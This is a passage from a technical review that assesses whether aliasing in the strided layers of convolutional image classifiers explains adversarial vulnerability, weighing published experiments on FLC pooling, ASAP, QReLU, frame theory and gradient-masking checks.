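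Blurring the row with [1,2,1]/4 before the difference filter removes the false ramp, because every blurred value is either (−e + 2e − e)/4 or (e − 2e + e)/4, and both equal 0. The two-dimensional attack works the same way. Multiplying the target by a checkerboard moves its spectrum to the corners of the frequency plane, far from most of the image's content, and subsampling folds the spectrum back to the centre.

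However, the blur does not make the layer immune, because the attacker can instead draw a faint real edge, with −e to its left and +e to its right. The table compares the two perturbations when the edge lines up with a sample that the stride keeps. The last column gives the largest factor by which the layer can increase the L2 size of any perturbation.

| Filter before the toy layer | Output for +e, −e, ... | Output at a faint edge | Largest L2 amplification |
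| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2e everywhere | 2e | 1.41 |
| [1,2,1]/4 | 0 | e | 0.71 |
| Ideal cut at π/2 | 0 | e | 1.00 |

The ideal cut removes all the aliasing and lowers the worst-case amplification from 1.41 to 1.00. The blur lowers it further, to 0.71, because it also weakens frequencies that would not have aliased. About half of the blur's benefit on this scale therefore comes from this smoothing, even though the example was built to show the danger of aliasing.

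The toy filter is also unusually favorable to the attacker. It doubles the amplitude of the fastest alternation a grid can hold and barely responds to smooth parts of an image. The averaging filter [1,1]/2 would reduce the same perturbation to zero. How much high-frequency energy reaches the smaller map therefore depends on the filters the network has learned.

### What folding gives an attacker

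The perturbation budget does not favour high frequencies. Under either norm, brightening every pixel by e uses as much of the budget as alternating between +e and −e. People notice high-frequency changes less, but this does not help an attack in standard robustness tests, because ε limits the size of a change, not its visibility.

The choice of norm matters more. With plain stride-2 subsampling of an image and no learned filter, an attacker limited to ε in the L-infinity norm can change each surviving pixel by up to ε, whether or not there is aliasing. Adding a [1,2,1] blur does not lower this limit, since brightening the whole image by ε still changes every pixel of the smaller image by ε.

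The attacker can halve the L2 size of a perturbation by changing only the quarter of the pixels that survive, instead of making the same change to every pixel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba similarly describe the discarded pixels as extra degrees of freedom for the attacker. The blur removes this advantage and halves the largest L2 change that the attacker can cause in the smaller image. Anti-aliasing should therefore help more against L2 attacks than against L-infinity attacks, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report.

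Attacks on image-resizing software show that aliasing can fool a classifier. Grabinski and colleagues describe an attack in which Xiao and colleagues hid a second image inside a larger one. The hidden image appears only when the software shrinks the picture to the classifier's input size, and the classifier then labels the hidden image. But this attacker can change the pixels that survive the shrinking by any amount, and the aliasing happens before the image reaches the network. The attack is therefore good evidence for the mechanism in the first three premises, but not that the mechanism is important inside a network when ε is small.

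### Whether later layers accept the false signal

The toy system has only one channel, so nothing later in the system could tell the false ramp from a real one. Real networks have many channels. Ribeiro and Schön found that redundancy among them helps a network distinguish waves despite aliasing, and the toy example shows how this can work.

A second filter, [1,1], also with stride 2, would add each pixel to its left neighbour. Its output is zero everywhere for the perturbation +e, −e, ..., but rises steadily for a real ramp, so a later layer could compare the two channels and reject the false ramp. The two channels together determine the original row exactly, so the attacker could make both look like a ramp only by making the row a real ramp.

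The third premise therefore requires both aliasing in each feature map and later layers that ignore information in other channels that would expose the false signal. This is plausible for a network trained only on clean images, since such patterns are rare in photographs and training does little to teach the network to check for them. Ribeiro and Schön's experiments do not settle this, because they tested noisy wave patterns rather than patterns designed by an attacker.

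### Where real attacks put their energy

One objection to the fourth premise is that adversarial perturbations are not confined to high frequencies. Grabinski and colleagues' review of earlier work describes how researchers first assumed that attacks act mainly on high frequencies. Yin and colleagues had found that standard networks are sensitive to high-frequency changes such as Gaussian noise and mostly resistant to low-frequency ones. Data augmentation made the networks less sensitive to high-frequency changes but more sensitive to low-frequency ones. Later studies by Hossain and colleagues and by Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations also contain lower frequencies. Hossain and colleagues reported that the spectrum of the perturbations differs considerably between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Maiya and colleagues also found that it varies.

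Grabinski and colleagues ran AutoAttack on standard and adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, subtracted the clean images from the attacked ones, and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Perturbations against the robust networks were mostly at low frequencies, while those against the standard network were more at middle frequencies. Perturbations were mainly at high frequencies only for networks that had lost their robustness during FGSM training.

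Grabinski and colleagues suggest that aliasing gives attacks a "backdoor" for high-frequency changes, and that adversarial training closes it and forces attacks to alter coarser structure. The shift towards low frequencies fits this account, but it would also occur if adversarial training made networks less sensitive to fine detail, regardless of why that detail had been harmful.

It is hard to tell whether the standard network's perturbations lie above or below the limit for stride-2 subsampling. That limit, π/2, is halfway along each axis of the spectrum, so energy described as being in the middle could fall on either side. The researchers show the spectra as pictures and do not report what share of the energy lies above the limit.

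Even that share would need to be compared with a baseline, because a perturbation spread evenly across frequencies, such as white noise, would have three quarters of its energy above the limit without exploiting aliasing in particular.

The spectrum of an input perturbation is also only a rough guide to what happens at the strided layers. ReLU may turn even a smooth change in brightness into high frequencies, which then alias when they reach a strided layer. An attack's input spectrum therefore cannot by itself show whether the attack works through aliasing.

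Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba visually compared adversarial perturbations against three kinds of network. Perturbations against the standard network did not resemble the attacked image. Those against an anti-aliased network followed the image's edges more closely, but not its colours or textures. Those against an adversarially trained network resembled the image most, especially in edges and texture. The comparison suggests that anti-aliasing makes attacks less noise-like, but it covers only a few examples at a small perturbation budget and cannot show how many attacks depended on aliasing.

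A more direct test would take a successful attack and, at each strided layer, remove only the part of the resulting change in activations that has folded down from high frequencies. If the network then classified the image correctly, the attack needed aliasing to succeed. Neither group reports such a test.

### Robust networks alias less

The main evidence connecting aliasing to adversarial robustness in trained networks is a correlation. To measure aliasing, Grabinski and colleagues run each strided convolution twice on the same input, once with stride 2 and once with stride 1. They crop the spectrum of the stride-1 output, as FLC pooling does, to get an alias-free version. The aliasing measure is the average difference between this spectrum and the one the network actually computes:

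AM = (1/K) Σₖ ‖Fₖ − F′ₖ‖₁

Here K is the number of feature maps, Fₖ is the alias-free spectrum of map k, and F′ₖ is its actual spectrum. The norm sums the absolute differences between the two spectra over all frequencies, so the measure is zero when there is no aliasing.

They first applied it to WRN-28-10, a wide ResNet with four strided convolutions, two of them in skip connections. They compared adversarially trained versions from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, with two versions that had standard training. Both standard networks fell to zero accuracy under AutoAttack and aliased much more than the robust ones. The correlation between aliasing and accuracy under attack was between −0.77 and −0.97 at the four convolutions.

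The pattern was similar in PreAct-ResNet-18, which has six strided convolutions in three stages. The robust networks aliased less in the first two stages, but not noticeably less in the last. Grabinski and colleagues suggest that the deepest feature maps represent the meaning of an image more than its layout, so aliasing may disturb them less.

They also trained several PreAct-ResNet-18s themselves. The table gives the aliasing measure for the first of the three stages. "Free" adversarial training takes less compute because it reuses each gradient computation for both the attack and the weight update.

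| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Aliasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.3% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 7.1% | 9.3 |
| FGSM, stopped early using PGD | 80.2% | 39.8% | 6.1 |
| FGSM, stopped early using the aliasing measure | 82.9% | 52.4% | 5.8 |
| Free | 83.9% | 48.1% | 5.6 |
| Recipe of Rice and colleagues | 84.6% | 46.7% | 4.0 |
| PGD | 85.1% | 56.4% | 6.3 |

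The correlation between aliasing and accuracy under PGD is −0.90 across all seven networks, but +0.19 among the five with substantial robustness. The PGD-trained network was the most robust, yet it aliased more than the other four in that group. So the overall correlation comes from the gap between these five networks and the other two. Within the five there is no sign of a relationship, though five networks are too few to rule one out.

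The measure also depends on the scale of the feature map. Doubling every value doubles the score, even though the proportion of the signal that aliases stays the same. A robust network could therefore score lower because its feature maps have smaller values or less contrast. Dividing the difference by the total size of the alias-free spectrum would help separate this effect from better filtering.

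### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Grabinski and colleagues found that the robust networks aliased less than the standard ones, but the networks also differed in how they were trained, and some of the robust ones had extra training data. Adversarial training penalises a network for reacting strongly to small changes in its input, and the network can reduce that penalty by responding less to fine detail. Its feature maps would then contain fewer high frequencies, so it would alias less even if aliasing had played no part in the original vulnerability.

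Alternatively, adversarial training may reduce aliasing because aliasing helps attackers. Either explanation would account for the correlation, and Grabinski and colleagues leave open whether networks with little aliasing are necessarily more robust. Of their two standard WRN-28-10s, the one from RobustBench aliased less than the one they trained, but AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both to zero. This is only weak evidence against a causal role for aliasing, because such a strong attack would hide small differences in robustness.

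In an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Grabinski and colleagues came closer to testing whether aliasing causes adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks that differed only in how they downsampled, both with and without FGSM attacks in training, and tested them against attacks with ε = 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Downsampling | Aliasing, standard training | Accuracy under attack, standard training | Aliasing, FGSM training | Accuracy under attack, FGSM training |
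| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strided convolution | 7.2 | 0% | 5.2 | 83.3% |
| Average pooling | 7.9 | 0% | 4.4 | 78.5% |
| Max-pooling | 27.1 | 0% | 12.1 | 37.7% |

After FGSM training, max-pooling had both the most aliasing and by far the lowest accuracy under attack, as the argument predicts. But average pooling aliased less than strided convolution, yet was slightly less robust. Max-pooling also differs from the other two in ways besides aliasing. An attacker can change its output by raising a single value in a window, whereas averaging dilutes that change. Max-pooling's larger outputs could also inflate the unscaled measure of aliasing.

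With standard training, max-pooling aliased more than three times as much as the other methods, but all three networks scored zero. The budget was again too large to reveal any difference between them. A comparison at smaller budgets, with several training runs for each method, would be more informative.

### Classifiers without strided layers

A network that never subsamples a feature map can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which suggests that aliasing is not necessary for vulnerability. Grabinski and colleagues trained a three-layer fully connected network, in which each unit receives input from the entire previous layer, on MNIST. It had about 40,000 parameters, close to the size of their convolutional network. It correctly classified 97.7% of clean images and none of the attacked ones.

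The convolutional network was more robust at small attack budgets ε, and the fully connected one at ε above 0.07. Above 0.1, both failed almost completely. A network can therefore be vulnerable without strided layers. Grabinski and colleagues note that a fully connected network also compresses the image as it maps many pixels to a few labels, although its hidden units have no spatial layout, which makes aliasing hard to measure.

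The perturbations against the fully connected network formed blocks centred on the digit, while those against the convolutional network consisted of fine structures across the whole image. Convolutional networks therefore seem to lead to fine-grained attacks, and aliasing is one possible cause.

Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, attribute the tendency towards high-frequency adversarial examples to convolution with small kernels rather than to aliasing. A network can have small kernels with or without a stride, so testing a convolutional network that keeps its maps at full resolution would help distinguish the two explanations. If attacks on it still used fine structures, the small kernels would be the more likely cause, whereas coarser attacks would favour aliasing.

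### What frame theory proves

The toy example showed that a strided layer can amplify some perturbations more than others. Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, derive a general relationship between this amplification and aliasing. They consider a linear layer Θ that applies several filters with the same stride, and look for constants A and B such that, for every input x,

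A‖x‖² ≤ ‖Θx‖² ≤ B‖x‖²

A set of filters that satisfies this with A above zero is called a frame. Since the layer is linear, the same limits apply to a perturbation, so one with L2 size δ changes the output by at most √B · δ. For the toy layer without a blur, the smallest possible B is 2, which gives the amplification of 1.41 in the earlier table. When A = B, the frame is called tight, and the layer amplifies every perturbation equally, so an attacker has no especially weak direction to exploit.

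Let ŵⱼ be the spectrum of filter j, d the stride, and the bar a complex conjugate. The behaviour of the layer depends on d functions of frequency:

Gₙ(ω) = (1/d) Σⱼ ŵⱼ(ω) · ŵ̄ⱼ(ω − 2πn/d), for n = 0, 1, ..., d − 1

G₀ is the total strength of the filters' response to a wave of frequency ω. The other functions, called aliasing terms here, compare the filters' response to that wave with their response to the waves that subsampling makes indistinguishable from it. Haider and colleagues prove that the frame is tight if and only if G₀ is the same positive number at every frequency and all the aliasing terms are zero.

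They also give a guarantee for layers that are not tight. A can be the smallest value of G₀ minus the summed sizes of the aliasing terms, provided this difference is positive, and B can be the largest value of G₀ plus the same sum. Smaller aliasing terms therefore give a narrower guaranteed range. For filters of limited length, it is enough to check tightness on a signal about twice as long as the kernel. The result then holds for all longer signals whose length is a multiple of the stride.

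These terms measure the aliasing that remains after adding the contributions of all the filters, unlike Grabinski and colleagues' score. For example, the filters [1,−1] and [1,1] with stride 2 each alias when taken alone, but their contributions to G₁ have opposite signs and cancel at every frequency, while G₀ is always 2. The pair is a tight frame, so its two channels together preserve the original row.

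FLC pooling, by contrast, removes the aliasing terms but also makes G₀ zero at the frequencies it discards, so it cannot form a tight frame on its own. The theorem therefore does not justify low-pass filtering. A layer can instead satisfy the theorem's conditions by keeping high frequencies and spreading them over channels whose aliases cancel.

Tightness does not guarantee robustness either. If A = B = 1, the layer passes on every perturbation with its L2 norm unchanged, and the classifier can still fail if a small change is enough to move the features across a decision boundary. A low-pass filter protects differently, by removing some perturbations along with some of the image.

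The analysis is for one-dimensional kernels and does not include ReLU. Haider and colleagues extend it to layers with several input channels, but a typical ResNet stage cannot be tight for all inputs because it halves the map's height and width and only doubles the number of channels. This leaves half as many outputs as inputs, so some information must be lost. For such layers, the theory can only describe how evenly they scale the inputs they do not discard.

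Large sets of random filters are close to tight. If the kernel length is a multiple of the stride, the aliasing terms average zero at initialisation. With suitable scaling and 256 filters on a single input channel, the theory bounds their variance between 0.004 and 0.008. So although random filters produce aliasing in individual channels, it can largely cancel across the layer before training starts.

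Haider and colleagues also trained single linear layers to reduce the aliasing terms. The layers became tight to within numerical precision, and computing the training objective was up to 32 times faster than with a common alternative. They did not attack any classifiers, and they leave larger networks for future work. Their theorems establish that aliasing affects how much a linear layer can amplify a perturbation, but not that successful attacks on trained classifiers depend on that amplification.

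### Aliasing as one cause among several

The vulnerability of fully connected networks and the existence of low-frequency attacks are serious objections to the claim that aliasing is the main cause of adversarial examples. They are weaker objections to Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's claim, because aliasing could help some attacks on convolutional networks even if other attacks succeed without it.

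This reply makes the argument easier to defend but weakens its practical conclusion. Accuracy under attack counts an image as safe only if the attack finds no successful perturbation within the budget. If a thousand perturbations would fool a network on some image and a filter blocks 900 of them, an attacker who knows about the filter can still use one of the other hundred, and the measured robustness does not improve.

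If aliasing is only a partial cause of adversarial vulnerability, removing it should help most at small perturbation budgets, where the attacker has fewer alternatives. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba's tests, anti-aliased networks resisted small perturbations better than standard ones, but at the largest L-infinity budget PGD still reduced their accuracy to below 6%. Many other defences would produce the same pattern, including one that merely smoothed the features, so this pattern is not enough to show that aliasing was the weakness the filters removed.

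## Attacks on anti-aliased networks: what the tests show

FLC pooling completely removes aliasing from a network's downsampling layers. If attacks on ordinary networks depend mainly on this aliasing, they should mostly fail against a network with FLC pooling. Grabinski and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without FLC pooling, using no adversarial examples, and attacked both versions. The table gives each version's accuracy.

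| Test | Unfiltered | FLC pooling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 95.08% | 94.66% |
| FGSM, L-infinity, 8/255 | 34.08% | 34.65% |
| PGD, L-infinity, 1/255 | 7.15% | 10.00% |
| PGD, L2, 0.5 | 6.68% | 11.27% |

Even with PGD limited to an eighth of the usual L-infinity budget, the network with FLC pooling classified only one image in ten correctly. The gains of 2.9 and 4.6 points are too large to be due to the choice of test images, but they come from a single pair of networks. Grabinski and colleagues call the gains marginal and conclude that removing aliasing does not make a network robust without adversarial training.

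FGSM did less damage than PGD despite having eight times the budget. A good score against FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a network has no adversarial examples, which matters for several of the results below.

### ASAP on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In the later ASAP paper, Grabinski and colleagues are more optimistic, claiming that better pooling makes networks "natively" robust, meaning robust without adversarial training. They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 with APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size, and averaged the accuracies over five training runs.

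| Network | Unfiltered | FLC pooling | ASAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 72.5% | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69.4% | 66.3% | 71.2% |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 66.0% | 68.0% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 75.6% | 77.7% | 78.2% |

FLC pooling lowered accuracy by about 3 points in two of the four networks. ASAP did better than FLC pooling in all four, by 0.6 to 4.9 points. Neither method lets any aliasing through when it downsamples, so the difference must have another source. ASAP applies a Hamming window, which reduces ringing and smooths the features, and it computes the Fourier transform differently so that repeated pooling does not shift the image. According to the text, ASAP gained more than 2.5 points in every network except PreAct-ResNet-18, but it gained 1.9 in Wide ResNet-50-2. Against FGSM, ASAP raised accuracy by about 1 point or less in two networks and lowered it by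 0.7 and 1.9 points in the other two.

The paper doesn't state the budget for these CIFAR-10 attacks. An unfiltered PreAct-ResNet-18 kept 69% accuracy here but only 7% in the FLC paper, so the budget was probably well below 1/255. The training here also differed in using label smoothing, which discourages full confidence and might make attacks that follow the loss less effective.

On ImageNet, Grabinski and colleagues give the budget as 1/255.

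| Network | FGSM, unfiltered | FGSM, FLC pooling | FGSM, ASAP | APGD, unfiltered | APGD, FLC pooling | APGD, ASAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 21.20% | 35.21% | 36.44% | 0.01% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.00% | 59.05% | 57.72% | 0.07% | 0.53% | 0.67% |
| ResNet-101 | 38.66% | 58.49% | 59.56% | 0.04% | 1.26% | 1.32% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 37.74% | 54.00% | 53.43% | 0.28% | 0.64% | 0.61% |
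| MobileNet-v2 | 14.29% | 25.21% | 25.58% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0.29% |

The gains against FGSM are large, but they nearly disappear against APGD at the same budget. ResNet-50 with FLC pooling withstands FGSM but not APGD on at least 58% of the test images, compared with 36% for the unfiltered network. So the filters mostly made adversarial examples harder to find with a single gradient step, rather than removing them. The unfiltered networks are again PyTorch's pretrained ones, so differences in training could explain some of the FGSM gains too.

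### Filtering around every nonlinearity

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba went further and modified every kind of layer that can cause aliasing. Before a layer with stride S, they blur the feature map to remove the frequencies that the smaller grid cannot represent. The theory determines this cutoff, so they don't have to tune the blur. For max-pooling, they blur once before taking the maximum and again before subsampling. They justify the first blur heuristically, by treating the maximum as irregular sampling that keeps one value per window.

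For ReLU, they enlarge the map by a factor of U and blur it to keep only the lowest 1/L of its original frequency range. A polynomial of degree d then creates no aliases if UL is at least d. A polynomial of degree 4 approximates ReLU well, so with their enlargement factor of 2, the blur must remove the upper half of the map's original frequency range. The network therefore smooths its features even in layers that never subsample. Some aliasing remains because the blur kernels have at most seven weights, and only three on maps less than 16 pixels high.

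They also replaced ReLU with a function of their own, the quantile-adjusted ReLU:

QReLU(Z) = max(Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0)

Z is one channel of the feature map and Z_q is its q-th quantile, with q = 0.4. If more than 40% of a channel's values are negative, QReLU adds a constant to every value so that only 40% are negative, then sets those to zero. Otherwise it acts like an ordinary ReLU. The reasoning is that ReLU resembles irregular sampling because it keeps positive values and discards negative ones, so keeping at least 60% of the values limits how much it can distort the map.

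Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba attacked VGG-11 and ResNet-50 with FGSM and 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet (64 by 64 pixel images). The table shows how anti-aliasing all five blocks changed accuracy relative to the plain network under PGD with an L-infinity budget.

| Network and data | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 86.5% to 83.1% | 30.6% to 54.8% | 3.4% to 22.3% | 0.0% to 1.8% |
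| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% to 87.4% | 11.7% to 61.7% | 0.4% to 25.7% | 0.0% to 5.7% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 55.0% to 39.5% | 4.2% to 14.0% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 0.0% to 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 66.6% to 48.5% | 4.0% to 21.8% | 0.4% to 4.6% | 0.0% to 0.3% |

The gains are large at 2/255, especially for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, but little of them remains at 8/255. Clean accuracy falls by 3 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 15 to 18 on TinyImageNet, where ResNet-50 loses as much on clean images as it gains at 2/255. Training usually took 10 to 30% longer than for the plain network, compared with 200 to 300% longer for adversarial training.

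The paper also says that anti-aliasing alone beat adversarial training against L2 FGSM at every budget in three of the four combinations, but its tables show this only for the two on CIFAR-10. Against PGD, adversarial training did better in all four combinations, at every budget and under both norms.

Cleaner downsampling can't easily explain both these gains and the FLC results. FLC pooling removes downsampling aliases more completely than a seven-weight kernel can, but the network using it had only 10% accuracy at 1/255, while the ResNet-50 here kept 62% under perturbations twice as large. The two unfiltered networks were much closer, at 7% and 12%. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than downsampling, such as the changes to ReLU, the additional smoothing or the rest of the training and attack set-up.

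Smoothing alone explains part of the gain on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tested a control that only blurs the input image, with the weights [1,4,6,4,1]. At 2/255 it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 11.7% to 29.7% and VGG-11's from 30.6% to 39.9%, more than a third of the full defence's gain in each case. It did not help on TinyImageNet. They treat the blur's weaker results as evidence for their more careful method, but one blur at the input is a poor comparison for filters throughout the network. A fairer control would apply equally strong smoothing where the theory does not require it.

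### Which changes make the difference

Anti-aliasing only the first few blocks worked about as well as anti-aliasing all of them. At the smallest perturbation budget, accuracy under attack always peaked with four or fewer blocks anti-aliased, and two or three came close to that peak except for ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet under PGD. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba suggest that filtering very small feature maps degrades the signal. The result agrees with the earlier finding that robust and ordinary networks alias about equally in their last stage. Another possible explanation is that early smoothing weakens the perturbation before later layers can amplify it.

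A second experiment, again at the smallest budget, tested the blurs and QReLU separately. The blurs alone gave about the same robustness as the full defence in VGG-11, but much less in ResNet-50. QReLU alone helped only a little, but adding it to the blurs helped a lot in ResNet-50. The proposed explanation is that when high frequencies dominate the input, even a little remaining aliasing is large compared with the true signal.

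QReLU has some connection to aliasing, because only the nonlinear part of an activation function can create new frequencies, and raising a channel's values makes ReLU more nearly linear. If those values are normally distributed around zero, the shift is a quarter of a standard deviation, and the share of the output's variance that is not a linear function of the input falls from 27% to 19%. This reduction is modest, given that ResNet-50's robustness seems to depend on QReLU.

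QReLU also has an effect unrelated to aliasing. If an attacker adds the same amount to every value in a channel, the quantile shifts by that amount and QReLU subtracts it, so the output does not change as long as the quantile stays negative. QReLU therefore cancels perturbations of frequency zero, which cannot alias. Unlike an ordinary ReLU, it also makes every output depend on the whole channel.

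So the improvement from adding QReLU is not good evidence that aliasing was the problem. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba report accuracy under attack but not how much aliasing remains in each version of the network, and measuring that would help. Another useful control would be to raise each channel by a fixed amount equal to QReLU's average shift, which would make ReLU more linear without cancelling uniform changes. If this did not change robustness, the aliasing explanation would be more convincing.

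Other work suggests that smoothness itself makes networks more robust. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) finds that smoothing the filters in networks with random spatial filters makes the trained networks significantly more robust to adversarial perturbations. Smoother filters also reduce aliasing wherever subsampling follows, so this result doesn't rule out reduced aliasing as the cause. But it shows that smoothing can improve robustness even when it isn't designed to match a sampling limit.

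### Combining filters with adversarial training

Most tests of anti-aliasing with adversarial training use FGSM, which a later section covers. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba instead trained with PGD, on batches that were half clean and half attacked. They anti-aliased only the first two blocks of the network. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the largest perturbation budget they tried for each norm.

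| Network and data | L-infinity, adversarial training | L-infinity, with filters | L2, adversarial training | L2, with filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 28.9% | 33.7% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 39.5% | 22.3% | 38.3% |
| VGG-11, TinyImageNet | 9.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 18.8% | 15.5% | 26.3% | 47.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, stayed level for VGG-11 on TinyImageNet, and rose by 1.4 and 2.3 points in the other two cases.

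Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba describe robustness under L-infinity attacks as statistically equal for filtered and unfiltered networks. This is roughly true at 2/255, where filtering changed the results by −0.5 to +2.5 points, but at 8/255 the filtered networks did worse in all four cases, by 1.0 to 3.3 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether these losses are real, but they give no sign of a benefit against the kind of attack used in training. The researchers suggest that the unfiltered networks may have overfitted to that attack.

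The L2 results look much better. A blur should produce some gain because it stops an attacker from saving L2 budget by changing only the pixels that survive subsampling. But blurring also weakens L2 perturbations that would not have aliased, so the gain doesn't show that reduced aliasing is the cause. The paper also doesn't give the unit of its L2 budgets, so we can't compare its results with other work that uses the usual budget of 0.5.

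The filtered ResNet-50 lost suspiciously little accuracy under L2 FGSM on TinyImageNet. It scored 57.0% on clean images, 56.3% at the smallest attack budget and 54.4% at four times that budget. The same attack reduced the unfiltered network's accuracy from 55.6% to 32.8%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba write that both L2 attacks appear "completely beaten" here, but the attacks may instead have failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

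### Gradient masking and the missing checks

Accuracy under PGD is an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where PGD fails. With gradient masking, this limit can be far above the true robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba argue that masking is not a concern for their defence, because it is fully differentiable and behaves the same way in training and testing. They say the network would not have trained properly if its gradients were misleading.

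Differentiability does not guarantee that a gradient-based attack such as PGD will work. For example, multiplying a trained network's class scores by 1,000 leaves it just as differentiable and doesn't change the label it gives any image, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the probability it assigns to the correct class can now be so close to 1 that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and can miss an adversarial example, which makes the image look safe.

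Successful training also doesn't prove that an attack can rely on a network's gradients. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over many images, and much of the learning happens before the network becomes confident. An attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels of one image after training has finished. For example, FGSM training can produce a differentiable network that has 90% accuracy against FGSM and almost zero against PGD.

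In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences against adversarial attacks. They found that seven relied on misleading gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. The causes were operations without a useful derivative, randomness, and gradients that vanish or explode. Vanishing or exploding gradients can occur in a differentiable network, so differentiability rules out only some forms of gradient masking.

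They also listed warning signs of masking. Attacks with many steps should do better than single-step ones, and the anti-aliased networks pass this check, since PGD lowered their accuracy more than FGSM did in every case. Attacks that use gradients should beat those that do not, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba tried only gradient attacks. Accuracy should also fall to zero as the budget grows, but for the filtered ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet it was still 47% at the largest L2 budget tested. The most impressive result in the paper is therefore unconfirmed, although this does not prove masking.

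QReLU could also interfere with PGD. The shift for a whole channel depends on the one or two values at its quantile, so part of the gradient concentrates on those positions. A small step can change which positions these are, which abruptly changes the gradient. The blurs are less of a concern because they are linear, so PGD can differentiate through them exactly.

Researchers usually address these doubts by running AutoAttack and then designing an adaptive attack for the particular defence. They can also craft adversarial images on one network and test them on another. The table shows which attacks the studies of anti-aliased networks used.

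| Networks | Gradient attack with many steps | Attack without gradients, or transferred | Full AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLC pooling, standard training | PGD | No | No |
| ASAP, standard training | APGD | No | No |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, standard training | PGD, 20 steps | No | No |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, PGD training | PGD, 20 steps | No | No |
| FLC pooling, FGSM training | PGD, 50 steps and 10 restarts | Square Attack and transferred images | Yes |

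Only the FGSM-trained networks went through the full set of tests. The missing tests matter less for networks that PGD or APGD already defeats, because a stronger attack could only lower their accuracy further. The finding that alias-free pooling gives almost no robustness on ImageNet at 1/255 would therefore hold under stronger attacks, but the 62% for ResNet-50 at 2/255 and the large L2 gains after PGD training could shrink.

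It is hard to guess how much AutoAttack would lower these accuracies. Among the networks that Grabinski and colleagues trained with FGSM, the one with FLC pooling had an accuracy of 38.4% under PGD and 36.7% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of an unfiltered network whose training they had stopped early fell from 11.8% under PGD to 3.8% under AutoAttack, even though PGD had used 50 steps and 10 restarts.

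### Robust networks that downsample differently

Studies of robust architectures offer some indirect evidence, because they vary downsampling on ImageNet without adding a low-pass filter. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks with about as many parameters as ResNet-50. They compared designs by training with a fast FGSM-based method and testing with 10-step PGD attacks, and they trained the final networks with multi-step attacks. In a companion paper, *Robust Principles* (2023), they tested more versions of the first layers. The table shows their results with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

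| First layers | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50: 7-by-7 filter, stride 2, then max-pooling | 56.1% | 30.6% |
| Max-pooling replaced by a later stride | 57.1% | 33.1% |
| 2-by-2 filter, stride 2 | 56.4% | 31.9% |
| 4-by-4 filter, stride 4 | 55.4% | 31.7% |
| 4-by-4 filter, stride 3 | 55.8% | 32.4% |
| 4-by-4 filter, stride 2 | 56.6% | 32.8% |
| 4-by-4 filter, stride 1 | 56.7% | 33.2% |

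With the 4-by-4 filter, each reduction in stride improved robustness. At stride 2, the 4-by-4 filter did 0.9 points better than the 2-by-2 one. Both results would be expected if aliasing helped the attacker, since a smaller stride causes less aliasing and a wider kernel has more capacity to learn a low-pass filter. But a smaller stride also preserves detail, and a wider kernel covers more of the image. Peng and colleagues attribute the gains to gentler downsampling and the overlap between neighbouring kernel positions, but don't say whether aliasing is involved.

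Replacing the max-pooling layer raised accuracy under attack by 2.5 points, even though it moved a subsampling step into the next block rather than removing it. The skip connection in that block then has to subsample as well, which ResNets normally do with a strided 1-by-1 convolution that cannot learn to filter. Peng and colleagues also tried removing the max-pooling without subsampling later. That network aliased at one fewer step but was slightly less robust than the one with the later stride, though still much more robust than ResNet-50. The benefit seems to come mainly from removing max-pooling.

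Max-pooling may be vulnerable for reasons other than aliasing. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2022) analyses the pooling layer just before the classifier, where a perturbation has disturbed each value in an H-by-W map by an amount between a and b. The expected size of the largest disturbance is at most

(b − a) · √(log(2HW) / 2)

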